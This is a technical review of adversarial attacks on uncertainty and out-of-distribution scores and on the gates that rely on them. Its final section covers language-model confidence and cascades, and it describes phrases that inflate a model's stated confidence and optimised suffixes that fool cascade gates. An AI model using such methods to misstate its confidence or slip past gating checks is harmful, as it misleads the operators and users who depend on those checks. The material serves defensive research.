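In all these attacks, the attacker wants a wrong answer and lowers the uncertainty to get it accepted. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, dropped the first requirement. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right, and an underconfidence attack raises it. With a budget of ε, both search for the change δ that solves

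minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε,

where γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence attack. In a hospital, the first could stop a doctor from checking a doubtful diagnosis, and the second could send so many cases for review that nobody has time for them. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks.

They compared three ways of lowering the uncertainty:

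- The minimum variance attack reduces the variance of the predictions directly.
- The auto-target attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes it towards whichever class the model already favours.

The stabilising attack doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, so it avoids the rise in variance that occurs there. It also doesn't require the correct label. It was the most effective of the three attacks against dropout, and neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy.

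The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and 150 steps of PGD. The targets included networks trained with dropout, networks with dropout added after training, and ensembles of five. Before the attacks, the ensembles and the networks trained with dropout had similar uncertainty. At 8/255, every attack reduced the ensemble's variance to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for the networks trained with dropout. Both values are far below the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used for digits, so a similar threshold would accept the attacked inputs in both cases.

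A likely reason for the difference is that the attacker can optimise against the ensemble's five fixed networks, whereas dropout uses new random versions at every check. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be harder to attack.

They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen, and rejected the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, this removed mostly unfamiliar images. When they attacked the unfamiliar images, the order gradually reversed, until those images had lower uncertainty than the familiar ones and the system rejected the familiar ones first. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with the rejection curves. At 8/255, the stabilising attack completely defeated the ensemble and the dropout added after training, but built-in dropout resisted it better.

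DUQ was easier to attack because it makes only one prediction and its uncertainty is the distance to the predicted class's centroid. Moving an image close to the wrong centroid both changes the answer and lowers the uncertainty. Small changes quickly weakened DUQ's ability to reject unfamiliar images, but larger budgets didn't completely reverse its ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images are hard to move close to a centroid. The attack may also have been unable to use the larger budgets, because its ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most about 2.5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

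In a smaller test on segmentation, the minimum variance attack had trouble lowering uncertainty at the edges of objects, where the label has to change from one pixel to the next. Pushing every pixel towards "background" worked better, because it left no objects in the output and therefore no edges. Uncertainty then fell across the whole image.

### Nearly every accepted answer wrong, with no answer changed

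An attack that lowers the uncertainty of every input lets every answer pass the uncertainty check, but the error rate among accepted answers can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate. An attacker who knows which answers are wrong can do more damage. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones. If a change to an input altered the predicted label, they halved the change and tried again, so every prediction stayed the same.

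The main example is EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier that gets 77.67% of ImageNet's validation images right. The attack doesn't change this accuracy, so about 22 answers out of 100 are wrong both before and after it. Before the attack, most of the wrong answers are near the bottom of the confidence ranking. Afterward they are at the top, so a gate that accepts only the 20 most confident answers out of 100 lets through almost nothing but errors.

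The paper describes the damage in two different ways. Its introduction says that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, while a caption says that the most confident 20% were almost all wrong. The measured results support the caption. Galil and El-Yaniv average the error rate among accepted answers over every possible coverage. If a share e of all answers is wrong, this average is about e when the ranking is random. The worst possible ranking, with every error at the top, gives

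e + e · ln(1/e).

For e = 0.2233 the worst case is 55.8%, and the attack reached 55.3%.

The table gives the same average for other confidence measures when the attacker has full access to the model. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Model and confidence measure | No attack | Budget of 0.13 | Budget of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
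| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 runs | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Ensembles clearly helped at the smaller budget but made little difference at the larger one. Dropout helped only slightly at either. The smaller budget, a change of 0.13 levels, is realistic only for an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the model, because an ordinary image file stores whole levels and saving to one would mostly erase the change.

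Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the weakest of the methods they attacked, while Galil and El-Yaniv describe ensembles as more resilient. These findings come from different comparisons. Ledda and colleagues compared the variance of ensembles with that of dropout on CIFAR-10. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network on ImageNet and measured how well confidence ranked the answers.

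In both of Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout models, attacking the softmax score of one ordinary run did more damage at the larger budget than attacking the dropout uncertainty. For MobileNetV2, with variance as the measure, the average error rose from 12.0% to 62.4% when the attack targeted softmax and to 45.3% when it targeted variance. As in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the most effective target was not the number that the gate checks.

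Attackers without access to the model did less damage. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten ResNet-50 networks as substitutes, with a budget of about 13 levels, and raised the average error of MobileNetV2 with dropout from 9.5% to 27.5%, close to the roughly 28% expected from accepting its answers at random. The attacker still has to see the model's predicted labels and know which are wrong.

A network can also learn when to reject an input. SelectiveNet does this with a separate output, trained to accept a chosen share of inputs. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, an attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.7% to 8.3%. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) combines several such outputs with confidence scores and a check for mismatched answers. When set to reject 10% of clean images, the detector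 was robust to all high-confidence attacks on handwritten digits, but to only 57.8% of those on CIFAR-10.

### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Ledda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also protects the network's uncertainty estimates. They ran two attacks on each image against 23 such networks from RobustBench, one to lower the entropy of the prediction and one to raise it. The gap between the two resulting entropies is the range of uncertainty that the attacker controls.

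On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across networks, where the highest possible entropy is 2.30. This range excludes one network whose design makes gradient-based attacks unreliable. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, where the highest possible entropy is 6.91.

Part of the explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less confident. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the images with a certain appearance belong to class A. With enough data, an ordinary network learns to give A a probability of 0.9. If z is the true share and an attacker can always shift the output by β, the best output for an adversarially trained network is

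z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. It is therefore harder for an attacker to reach any given level of confidence. But clean images also get lower confidence, so a developer who wants to accept as many of them as before must lower the threshold, which removes some of the protection. The derivation covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker.

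A ranking test is more informative for a gate. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from unfamiliar classes and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. Without the attack, six adversarially trained networks separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. At an attack strength of 8/255, five of them fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth fell to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Adversarial training thus prevented a complete reversal in most of the networks, but they still separated the groups poorly. The study measured only the entropy of single networks, so it does not show how adversarial training would affect dropout or ensembles.

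Galil and El-Yaniv found less benefit from adversarial training when they attacked an adversarially trained EfficientNet. At a budget of 0.13 levels, its average error was 14.5%, about half that of the ordinary version. At 1.3 levels it was 57.0%, close to the worst possible value. This network may have been less robust than the RobustBench networks because its training method was meant to improve image recognition. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also reports that attacks on entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust to standard attacks.

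### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies find that uncertainty rises under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), FGSM and PGD caused a landmine classifier to give wrong answers, with much higher dropout uncertainty than on the clean image. PGD often lowers uncertainty elsewhere, so the effect evidently depends on the model and the attack budget as well as the attack. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) also found higher uncertainty in a LiDAR system when false points were scattered evenly over the scene. *USAD* (2026), which combines uncertainty with a statistical test, reports detection scores against one standard attack that rise from 0.20 at the smallest of eight budgets to 1.00 at the largest. Monitoring uncertainty can catch many existing attacks, but the attacks in these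 studies did not try to lower it.

Attacks that target a model's uncertainty have become more general. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), the attacker chooses a full target distribution of predictions, then changes the input to bring the model's distribution as close to it as possible. The attack works on models whose predictions the attacker can only sample, as with dropout, although the main version assumes full knowledge of the model. It can change a predicted value, its spread or both. In a classification test, the model's uncertainty no longer separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones after the attack.

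## Scores for unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is meant to measure how unlike the training data an input is, which makes it a more direct check than disagreement between networks. The invoice system could use one to send a passport or a restaurant menu to the clerk, even if the field classifier had confidently found a "total due" on it. Many of these scores are easy to add because they need only a trained classifier and some ordinary data for setting a threshold.

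### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, max_k p_k, which the gates already use as confidence. A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliar input.

The energy score uses the logits before the softmax turns them into shares:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

High energy counts as suspicious. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 give an energy of −3.4, and logits of 13, 12 and 11 give −13.4. The largest softmax probability is 0.67 in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. Energy also depends on the overall size of the logits, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images, so their energy tends to be higher.

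The third score measures distance in feature space. The last layer of a network computes the logits from a list of features, h. The developer records the average features μ_k of each class's training examples and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D²(x) = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

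Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an input differs from the nearest class average by 0.5 in each. If each difference is divided by the feature's standard deviation, the squared distance is 0.25 + 25, so almost all of it comes from the feature that varies less. DUQ also uses distances to class centres, but it needs a specially trained network.

### Confidence far from the training data

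An input can be very unlike the training data and still get high confidence. Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019 for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose a network sorts items into classes A and B by a single measurement x, and the training values lie between 0 and 3. As before, a positive logit means A and a negative one means B. The network has learned

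z(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

Up to x = 1 the logit is 1, so the answer is A with a confidence of 0.73. The logit then falls to −1 at x = 2 and follows the straight line 1 − x for all larger x. The confidence in B is 0.88 at x = 3, the edge of the training data, and 0.9999 at x = 10, where the network has seen no examples.

A large ReLU network also consists of a finite number of linear pieces. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and every logit then changes at a constant rate. The softmax share of the class whose logit has the highest rate approaches 1, unless logits tie for the highest rate, as they do to the left of x = 1 in the example, where z stays the same. If the highest rate is positive, the energy score also makes the input look more and more familiar. The Mahalanobis distance usually grows, which makes the input look less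 familiar.

The proof has little bearing on ordinary images because it scales inputs up without limit, and pixel brightness has a maximum. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence usually separates unfamiliar images within the normal brightness range from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

They also found that overlap caused more of the remaining failures than extrapolation far from the data did. In an overlap, the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same final features as a familiar one, so no score based on those features can tell them apart. Pre-trained networks had less overlap. The softmax score can flag an unfamiliar image while accepting 95% of familiar ones only if the image lands closer to a decision boundary than almost all the training data. A score based on the density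 of the features only requires the image to land outside the training clusters.

### Two different questions

An attacker may slightly alter a familiar image, such as an ordinary invoice, so that the model misreads it, and the developer hopes the OOD score will flag the altered image. Or the attacker may alter an unfamiliar image, which the score would normally flag, until it scores as familiar. A score that detects one kind of attack won't necessarily detect the other.

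There is no strong reason to expect a score for unfamiliar input to flag the altered invoice, because it is still an invoice. The alteration may give it unusual features, but a stronger attack can make them normal again. Suppose one feature averages 0 for the digit 1 and 10 for the digit 7, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An attack that moves this feature of a 1 from 0 to 5 puts it at a squared distance of 25 from both classes, which is highly suspicious. If the attack moves the feature further, to 9, the squared distance to the nearest class falls to 1, which is normal for a genuine 7. Like the variance of several predictions, the distance can peak near the decision boundary and then fall as the attack gets stronger.

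### Altered images of familiar things

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested whether OOD scores can be used to tell attacked images from clean ones. They attacked test images for four classifiers trained on ImageNet, using ten methods that included PGD, DeepFool and Square. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and none targeted the OOD scores.

Their own detector combines three scores:

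- The first is energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on ordinary images.
- The second estimates how close the decision is to changing. It divides the gap between the top logit and the average of the next four by how quickly that gap changes with the features.
- The third compares the prediction for the original image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one.

The detector gives more weight to whichever score is furthest above its normal range. Gursoy and Mansard warn that mirroring is unsafe for digits and readable text, so the third score would need changes to suit the invoice system.

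The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four classifiers. The middle column shows how well each score detected unfamiliar images when no attacker was involved.

| Score | Unfamiliar images | Attacked familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| TriScore | 0.83 | 0.66 |

A score that is good at spotting new kinds of image can do little better than guessing on attacked ones. Under attack, TriScore had the best average of the 16 methods on every classifier, but its results ranged from only 0.62 on ResNet-50 to 0.72 on RegNet, with 0.63 on ViT-B/16. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it caught only 6.4% to 13.2% of attacked ones, depending on the classifier.

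### Combining scores

Combining scores can catch more unfamiliar inputs because different scores make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 30% of unfamiliar inputs and their errors are independent, both miss the same input only 9% of the time. However, combining them also causes more false alarms. If each check independently stops 5% of familiar inputs, the two together stop almost 10%.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) proposes two scores whose errors should rarely coincide. It splits an image's features into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it. The first score, energy, measures confidence, which depends largely on the first part. The remainder does not affect the predicted class's logit, but the researchers found that it tends to point in a characteristic direction for genuine members of a class. The second score is the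 cosine of the angle between the remainder and that direction.

The energy and direction scores were only weakly correlated in two test settings (0.30 and 0.40). Across five combinations of classifier and dataset, energy alone had an average AUROC of 0.806, the direction score had 0.813, and their sum had 0.849. Adding the scores improves detection of input that is unfamiliar by accident, with almost no extra computation.

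The main experiments include no attackers, and low correlation on a random sample is weak evidence about inputs that somebody has chosen. If any permitted change passes both checks, an attacker can search for it, even if both checks rarely fail together by accident. Separating the features into two parts might make this easier, because strengthening one part need not disturb the other. Nobody has shown that a small change to the pixels could pass both of CORE's checks, but CORE's design does not rule it out.

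Adding the scores creates another weakness, because a very high score can cancel a very low one. Yang and colleagues describe the sum as raising an alarm if either score is abnormal, which is not always true. Suppose the detector flags an input when the sum of its standardised scores is below −2. An input with a direction score of −4 and an average energy score of 0 is flagged. If an attack raises the energy score to 2.5, the sum is −1.5 and the input passes, although its direction is as abnormal as before. A separate threshold for each score would avoid this.

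Gursoy and Mansard tested an attacker who knew their detector. The attack raised the classifier's error while lowering the TriScore value, in 40 steps with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of 2,000 images per classifier that were both misclassified and undetected, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images.

| Classifier | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
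| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The detector seemed safest on Swin-T when the attack targeted only the classifier, but it failed most often on Swin-T once the attack also took the detector into account. On Swin-T, it caught far more of the classifier-only attack than of the ten attacks in the main test, where it caught 6.8%. The paper does not explain this difference.

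The result also depends on how the attacker balances two aims. When the attack gave the detector four times as much weight as the classifier, its success rate fell to between 15% and 24%.

The attacked images also got past simpler scores that the attack had not targeted. Five of these scores, including softmax confidence and energy, each missed at least 99% of the images. They failed on the same images because one search had moved those images into a region where all five scores gave normal values.

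### Unfamiliar images made to look familiar

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked the out-of-distribution (OOD) score itself in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. In their tests, a high score means that an image is familiar. One attack raises the scores of unfamiliar images so that they pass as familiar, and another lowers the scores of familiar images, which causes false alarms.

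Their defence, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the image with random noise and scores each one. It uses the median score, S_med, and the typical distance of the 25 scores from that median, σ_med. The idea is that noise disturbs the scores of familiar images less. If S_med is above a cut-off c, which 95% of familiar images exceed, the final score is

c + (S_med − c)·(1 + λ/σ_med),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Otherwise the final score is just S_med. With c = 0.8, λ = 0.05 and a median of 0.9, an image whose scores typically vary by 0.01 gets 1.4, and one whose scores vary by 0.05 gets 1.0. An image with a median of 0.7 gets no bonus, however stable its scores are. Without this condition, ROSS would reward images that consistently look unfamiliar.

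The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against six other image collections, with the softmax score alone and with ROSS added. Each attack took 40 steps.

| Change per pixel | Softmax, unfamiliar images raised | Softmax, familiar images lowered | ROSS, unfamiliar images raised | ROSS, familiar images lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4/255 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
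| 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Gursoy and Mansard measured an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 for the softmax score without an attack, using the same type of network, on five of the six collections. The strongest attack on the unfamiliar images almost completely reversed the ranking. ROSS prevents the reversal, but at the largest budget it is barely better than guessing. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images still accepts about 90% of the attacked unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, ROSS raised the AUROC at that budget from 0.06 to 0.38, which is still worse than guessing.

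ROSS also has a drawback when there is no attack. Its AUROC with the softmax score was then 0.84, lower than the softmax score alone achieved in the other study. The amount of noise controls the trade-off between performance on unattacked images and performance under attack. With a different base score, a quarter of the usual noise gave an AUROC of 0.91 on unattacked images and 0.19 under the strongest attack, while two and a half times the usual noise gave 0.59 and 0.50.

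The main attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, by averaging over its random noise, but this did less damage. They attribute this to noisy gradients. An ideal direct attack would do at least as much damage as the main attacks, so the figures for ROSS are upper limits on its robustness.

### Training the network for attacked images

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) changed both the network and the score. They trained the network on attacked images while keeping the examples of each class close together in feature space, and adjusted the training so that small changes to the network's weights would not sharply increase its loss. Their score, SaGD, is the distance from an input to one of its nearest training examples.

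The attacks altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network from 0.968 to 0.736. SaGD's AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.947, and its lowest against the five main attacks was 0.930.

These look like the best results of the three studies, but the attacks were standard attacks on classifiers, and the paper doesn't say that they targeted the distance score. The results suggest that they did not. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 0.873 on clean images and 0.881 under PGD. An effective attack on the detector should never raise its AUROC, because the attacker could do better by leaving the images unchanged. Li and colleagues also test a method called adaptive PGD, but "adaptive" refers to how the attack adjusts its steps, not to knowledge of the defence.

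SaGD also has a different aim from TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard want a detector to flag an attacked photograph of a familiar object, while Li and colleagues count that as a false alarm because the object belongs to a class the network was trained on. A perfect SaGD score would therefore let every altered invoice through. This is reasonable if the text reader still reads those invoices correctly, but an OOD result cannot show that it does. If the reader misreads them, SaGD will, by design, not flag the invoices the company needs to stop.

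### Proofs for small changes

Certified OOD detection avoids the problem of weak test attacks by proving an upper bound on the model's confidence for an unfamiliar image. The bound holds for any attack that changes each pixel by at most ε.

For the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, a bound on the confidence is easy to prove, because changing every pixel by up to ε moves the logit by at most 100ε. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a logit of 0.2 and each pixel can change by up to 0.01. The logit can then rise to at most 1.2, which is a confidence of 0.77, so a gate that requires a confidence of 0.8 will stop every version of the image within that limit. If the limit is 0.04, the bound on the confidence rises to 0.985, and the gate is no longer guaranteed to stop every version.

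A developer can calculate the range of values that each unit in a deep network could take, one layer at a time. This ignores that many of these values can't occur together, so the ranges become too wide and the final bound may be useless. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) therefore trained networks to keep this bound low around unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they allowed brightness changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 2.5 levels out of 255. Stronger guarantees tended to make the networks worse at recognising unaltered images as unfamiliar.

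Meinke and colleagues (2022) reduced this cost by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate, certified detector. If the detector gives an input a probability q of being familiar, and the classifier gives class k a share p_k, the final confidence in that class is

q·p_k + (1 − q)/K.

The added term is the same for all K classes, so it doesn't change the classifier's answer or accuracy. The confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes and a proof that q stays below 0.3, the confidence stays below 0.37, however high the ordinary classifier's own confidence is.

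Both guarantees apply to unfamiliar images that someone alters to look familiar. They can limit the confidence given to a slightly altered restaurant menu, but they don't cover a genuine invoice altered so that 1,840.00 reads as 7,840.00. The certified detector may correctly treat that page as familiar, and the combined score then depends on the classifier the attacker has fooled.

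## Confidence in chains of language models

Most of the scores discussed so far come from models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so to get a single confidence score, a developer has to combine many probabilities or prompt the model for a number. Companies use such scores to save money by having a cheap model answer first and calling an expensive, better one only if confidence is low. An attacker may want to raise the score so that the better model isn't called, or lower it to get the better model's answer at the cheap model's price.

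### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest score is the probability of the token that contains the answer, such as the "B" in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, a common choice is the inverse of the perplexity,

exp((1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})),

where x is the input and y_1 to y_N are the tokens of the answer. This is the same geometric mean that some text readers use, and it can likewise hide one doubtful token among many confident ones.

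A third method samples several answers and measures how well they agree. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sample five answers and compare the words in each pair. The similarity of two answers is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The invoice is paid" and "The invoice is unpaid" share three of five words, so they score 0.6 although they contradict each other. The final score is the average over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, so the lowest possible score is 0.2.

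The fourth method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage next to its answer. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide. But the percentage is itself generated text and need not match those probabilities.

### Stated confidence under attack

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested stated confidence on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their basic prompt, they asked the model for an answer and its confidence as a percentage. In other prompts, they asked it to reason first, to give a percentage for each step of its reasoning, or to answer three times so that they could average the percentages.

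One attack replaced, swapped or removed words in the question, keeping its meaning roughly the same, to find versions that lowered the stated confidence. It stopped as soon as the answer changed. On TruthfulQA with the basic prompt, the average confidence of Llama-3-70B fell only from 90.8% to 88.2%, yet 17.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Of the answers that had already been wrong, 37.5% changed.

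Confidence fell on 18.5% of the questions, and the average drop on those was 13.6 points. Obadinma and Zhu also found that the largest changes in confidence came on questions where the answer changed, so a gate might catch more of the new errors than one would expect from the average drop of 2.6 points across all questions. The attack also could not lower confidence further once it had changed an answer. Across all three question sets and four prompts, it lowered the same model's confidence by an average of 4.7 points and changed 26.6% of the originally correct answers.

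Attacks that did not target confidence had a similar effect. Obadinma and Zhu tested GPT-3.5 on a public collection of film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, while its stated confidence fell from 92.7% to 90.4%.

Stated confidence also changes little when a question is damaged without adversarial intent. When the researchers removed a question's words one at a time, starting with the most important, two models changed their answers more and more often, but their average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the question gone. A threshold on stated confidence may therefore miss accidental damage as well as attacks.

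A fraudster would want to raise the confidence, which none of these attacks attempted. Obadinma and Zhu expected little room for an increase because the models were already so confident. But in a separate test, they added short phrases about confidence to the question. A phrase claiming complete confidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from about 95% to 100% with the basic prompt. With the prompt that asked for a percentage at each step, which had produced the most cautious scores, it raised the average from about 69% to 97%. The same phrases had less effect in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes.

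Attacks could also lower the scores without changing the question. Adding an optimised string of words to the system prompt cut Llama-3-8B's average confidence by up to 29.5 points, though the same method lowered GPT-3.5's by an average of only 1.6 points. Paraphrasing the prompt was a poor defence because it also changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of unattacked prompts.

### How a cascade adds to the error

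A cascade is a chain of models arranged from lowest to highest cost. After each model except the last, a gate either stays shut and returns that model's answer, or opens and passes the query to the next model.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, derive how much accuracy this costs compared with using the last model for everything. Every query stops at exactly one stage. For stage i, let a_i be the share of queries that stop there, e_i the error rate of that stage's model on those queries, and r_i the error rate that the last model would have had on the same queries. With L stages, the cascade's total error is

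a_1·e_1 + a_2·e_2 + … + a_L·e_L,

and the last model's error on its own is

a_1·r_1 + a_2·r_2 + … + a_L·r_L.

The final terms are equal, because the last model answers those queries in both cases. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves

extra error = Σ_{i<L} a_i·(e_i − r_i).

Each early stage's contribution is the share of queries that stop there, multiplied by the difference between its model's error and the last model's error on those queries.

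In a hypothetical cascade of two models, 70% of clean queries stop at the small model, which gets 5% of them wrong. The large model would get 3% of them wrong, so the cascade's error rate is 1.4 points higher (0.7 × 2 points) than if the large model handled every query. That may be acceptable given the compute saved. Under attack, 90% of queries stop at the small model, which gets 40% of them wrong, while the large model would get 10% wrong. The cascade's error rate is then 27 points higher (0.9 × 30 points) than the large model's.

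Most of this increase comes from the small model's errors. If the attack had only raised the share of queries that stop early, the extra error would have been 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 points. If it had only widened the difference in error, the extra error would have been 0.7 × 30%, or 21 points. But a gate that recognised the attack could have prevented most of the damage. If it had let only 10% of queries stop at the small model, with the same error rates on them, the extra error would have been 3 points.

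The formula holds for any cascade, but Sun and colleagues need a further assumption to conclude that a cascade always makes more errors than its last model. They assume that, on every group of queries that stops early, the last model is at least as accurate as the model that answered, and that it is more accurate on at least one group. They call this condition mild, but their own results contain exceptions. On a set of news headlines about gold prices, a cascade of GPT-2 and Phi-3 Medium was 78% accurate on clean input, while Phi-3 Medium alone was 76% accurate. A small model can correctly answer some queries that a large one gets wrong, and a good gate keeps some of those answers. On four other datasets, the same cascade was half a point to one point less accurate than its last model.

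### Keeping the stronger model out

The full study covers 33 cascades, 23 with two stages and ten with three, and nine datasets for tasks including news classification, question answering and arithmetic. The gate in these cascades is a separate small language model trained to judge whether an answer is right, so the confidence estimate does not come from the answering model. This design follows FrugalGPT, an early cascade that reportedly cut costs by up to 98.3% with little loss of performance.

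The attacker adds a few tokens to the end of the query to make the small model answer wrongly and to control the gate's decision. Tokens that change the gate's decision can accidentally correct the small model's answer, so the attacker favors ones that leave the error in place. An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy tries to make the gate accept the wrong answers, while one who wants to raise costs tries to make it send every query to the large model.

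The table gives the results for the gold headlines, with GPT-2 as the small model and Phi-3 Medium as the large one. Cost is a weighted count of tokens, adjusted for the size of the models.

| Text added to the query | Sent to the large model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 78% | 13.4 |
| Random tokens | 69% | 69.5% | 16.8 |
| Attack on the small model only | 72% | 69% | 20.2 |
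| Attack on the gate only | 45% | 46.5% | 15.2 |
| Attack on both, to reduce accuracy | 21% | 23% | 7.3 |
| Attack on both, to raise cost | 84.5% | 63% | 22.5 |

Random tokens serve as benign noise here, and the gate correctly responded to them by sending more queries to the large model. It also did so when the attack targeted only the small model, and accuracy was about the same as with random tokens. When the attack also targeted the gate, the share of queries sent to the large model fell to less than half its normal level. The pattern was the same on the four other datasets tested with this cascade. Random tokens raised the share by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the attack on both the small model and the gate lowered it to between 17.5% and 26.5%.

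The attack on accuracy also cut the cost by almost half, so an operator who monitored only cost would see an improvement. Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring how often queries reach the larger models, which could expose a large attack but would be unlikely to expose a small one. If 1% of the queries were attacked and behaved as in the table, the share of queries sent to the large model would fall from 55% to 54.7%.

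At most, accuracy in the study fell by 84.6%, token cost rose by 148.9% and running time rose by 108.9%. The paper's tables give changes relative to the starting value, so a fall from 78% to 21% counts as 73.1%, and these maximums are best read the same way.

GPT-2 is an easy target because it dates from 2019 and got fewer than half of the clean headlines right. In a test more relevant to current systems, Sun and colleagues added the text they had optimised against this cascade to queries for cascades of commercial models. They had optimised the text without access to those models or their gates. The last two columns apply the formula for extra error to the measured accuracies.

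| First and last model | Cascade accuracy, clean and attacked | Last model alone, clean and attacked | Extra error, clean | Extra error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Phi-3 Medium (attacked directly) | 78.0%, 21.0% | 76.0%, 63.0% | −2.0 points | 42.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5%, 76.0% | 94.5%, 87.0% | 1.0 point | 11.0 points |
| Grok-3-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0%, 74.5% | 94.0%, 88.0% | 0 points | 13.5 points |
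| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0%, 75.5% | 92.0%, 89.0% | 1.0 point | 13.5 points |

The attack did less damage to the commercial cascades, but it still removed most of the benefit of having a second model. The cascade ending in Claude Opus 4.5 was 12.5 points more accurate than Grok-3-mini alone on clean input, but only 3.5 points more accurate under attack. The accuracy of the gate's decisions fell from 96% to 74%. These gates were small models such as BERT. A stronger gate might hold up better, though it would also reduce the savings.

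Adding a third stage did not reliably help. One cascade of three open models fell from 76.5% to 13.0%, although its last model still scored 63.0% on the attacked queries. The same three models with different gates fell from 77.0% to 30.5%. The other eight three-stage cascades lost about 17 to 23 points, as much as the commercial pairs or slightly more.

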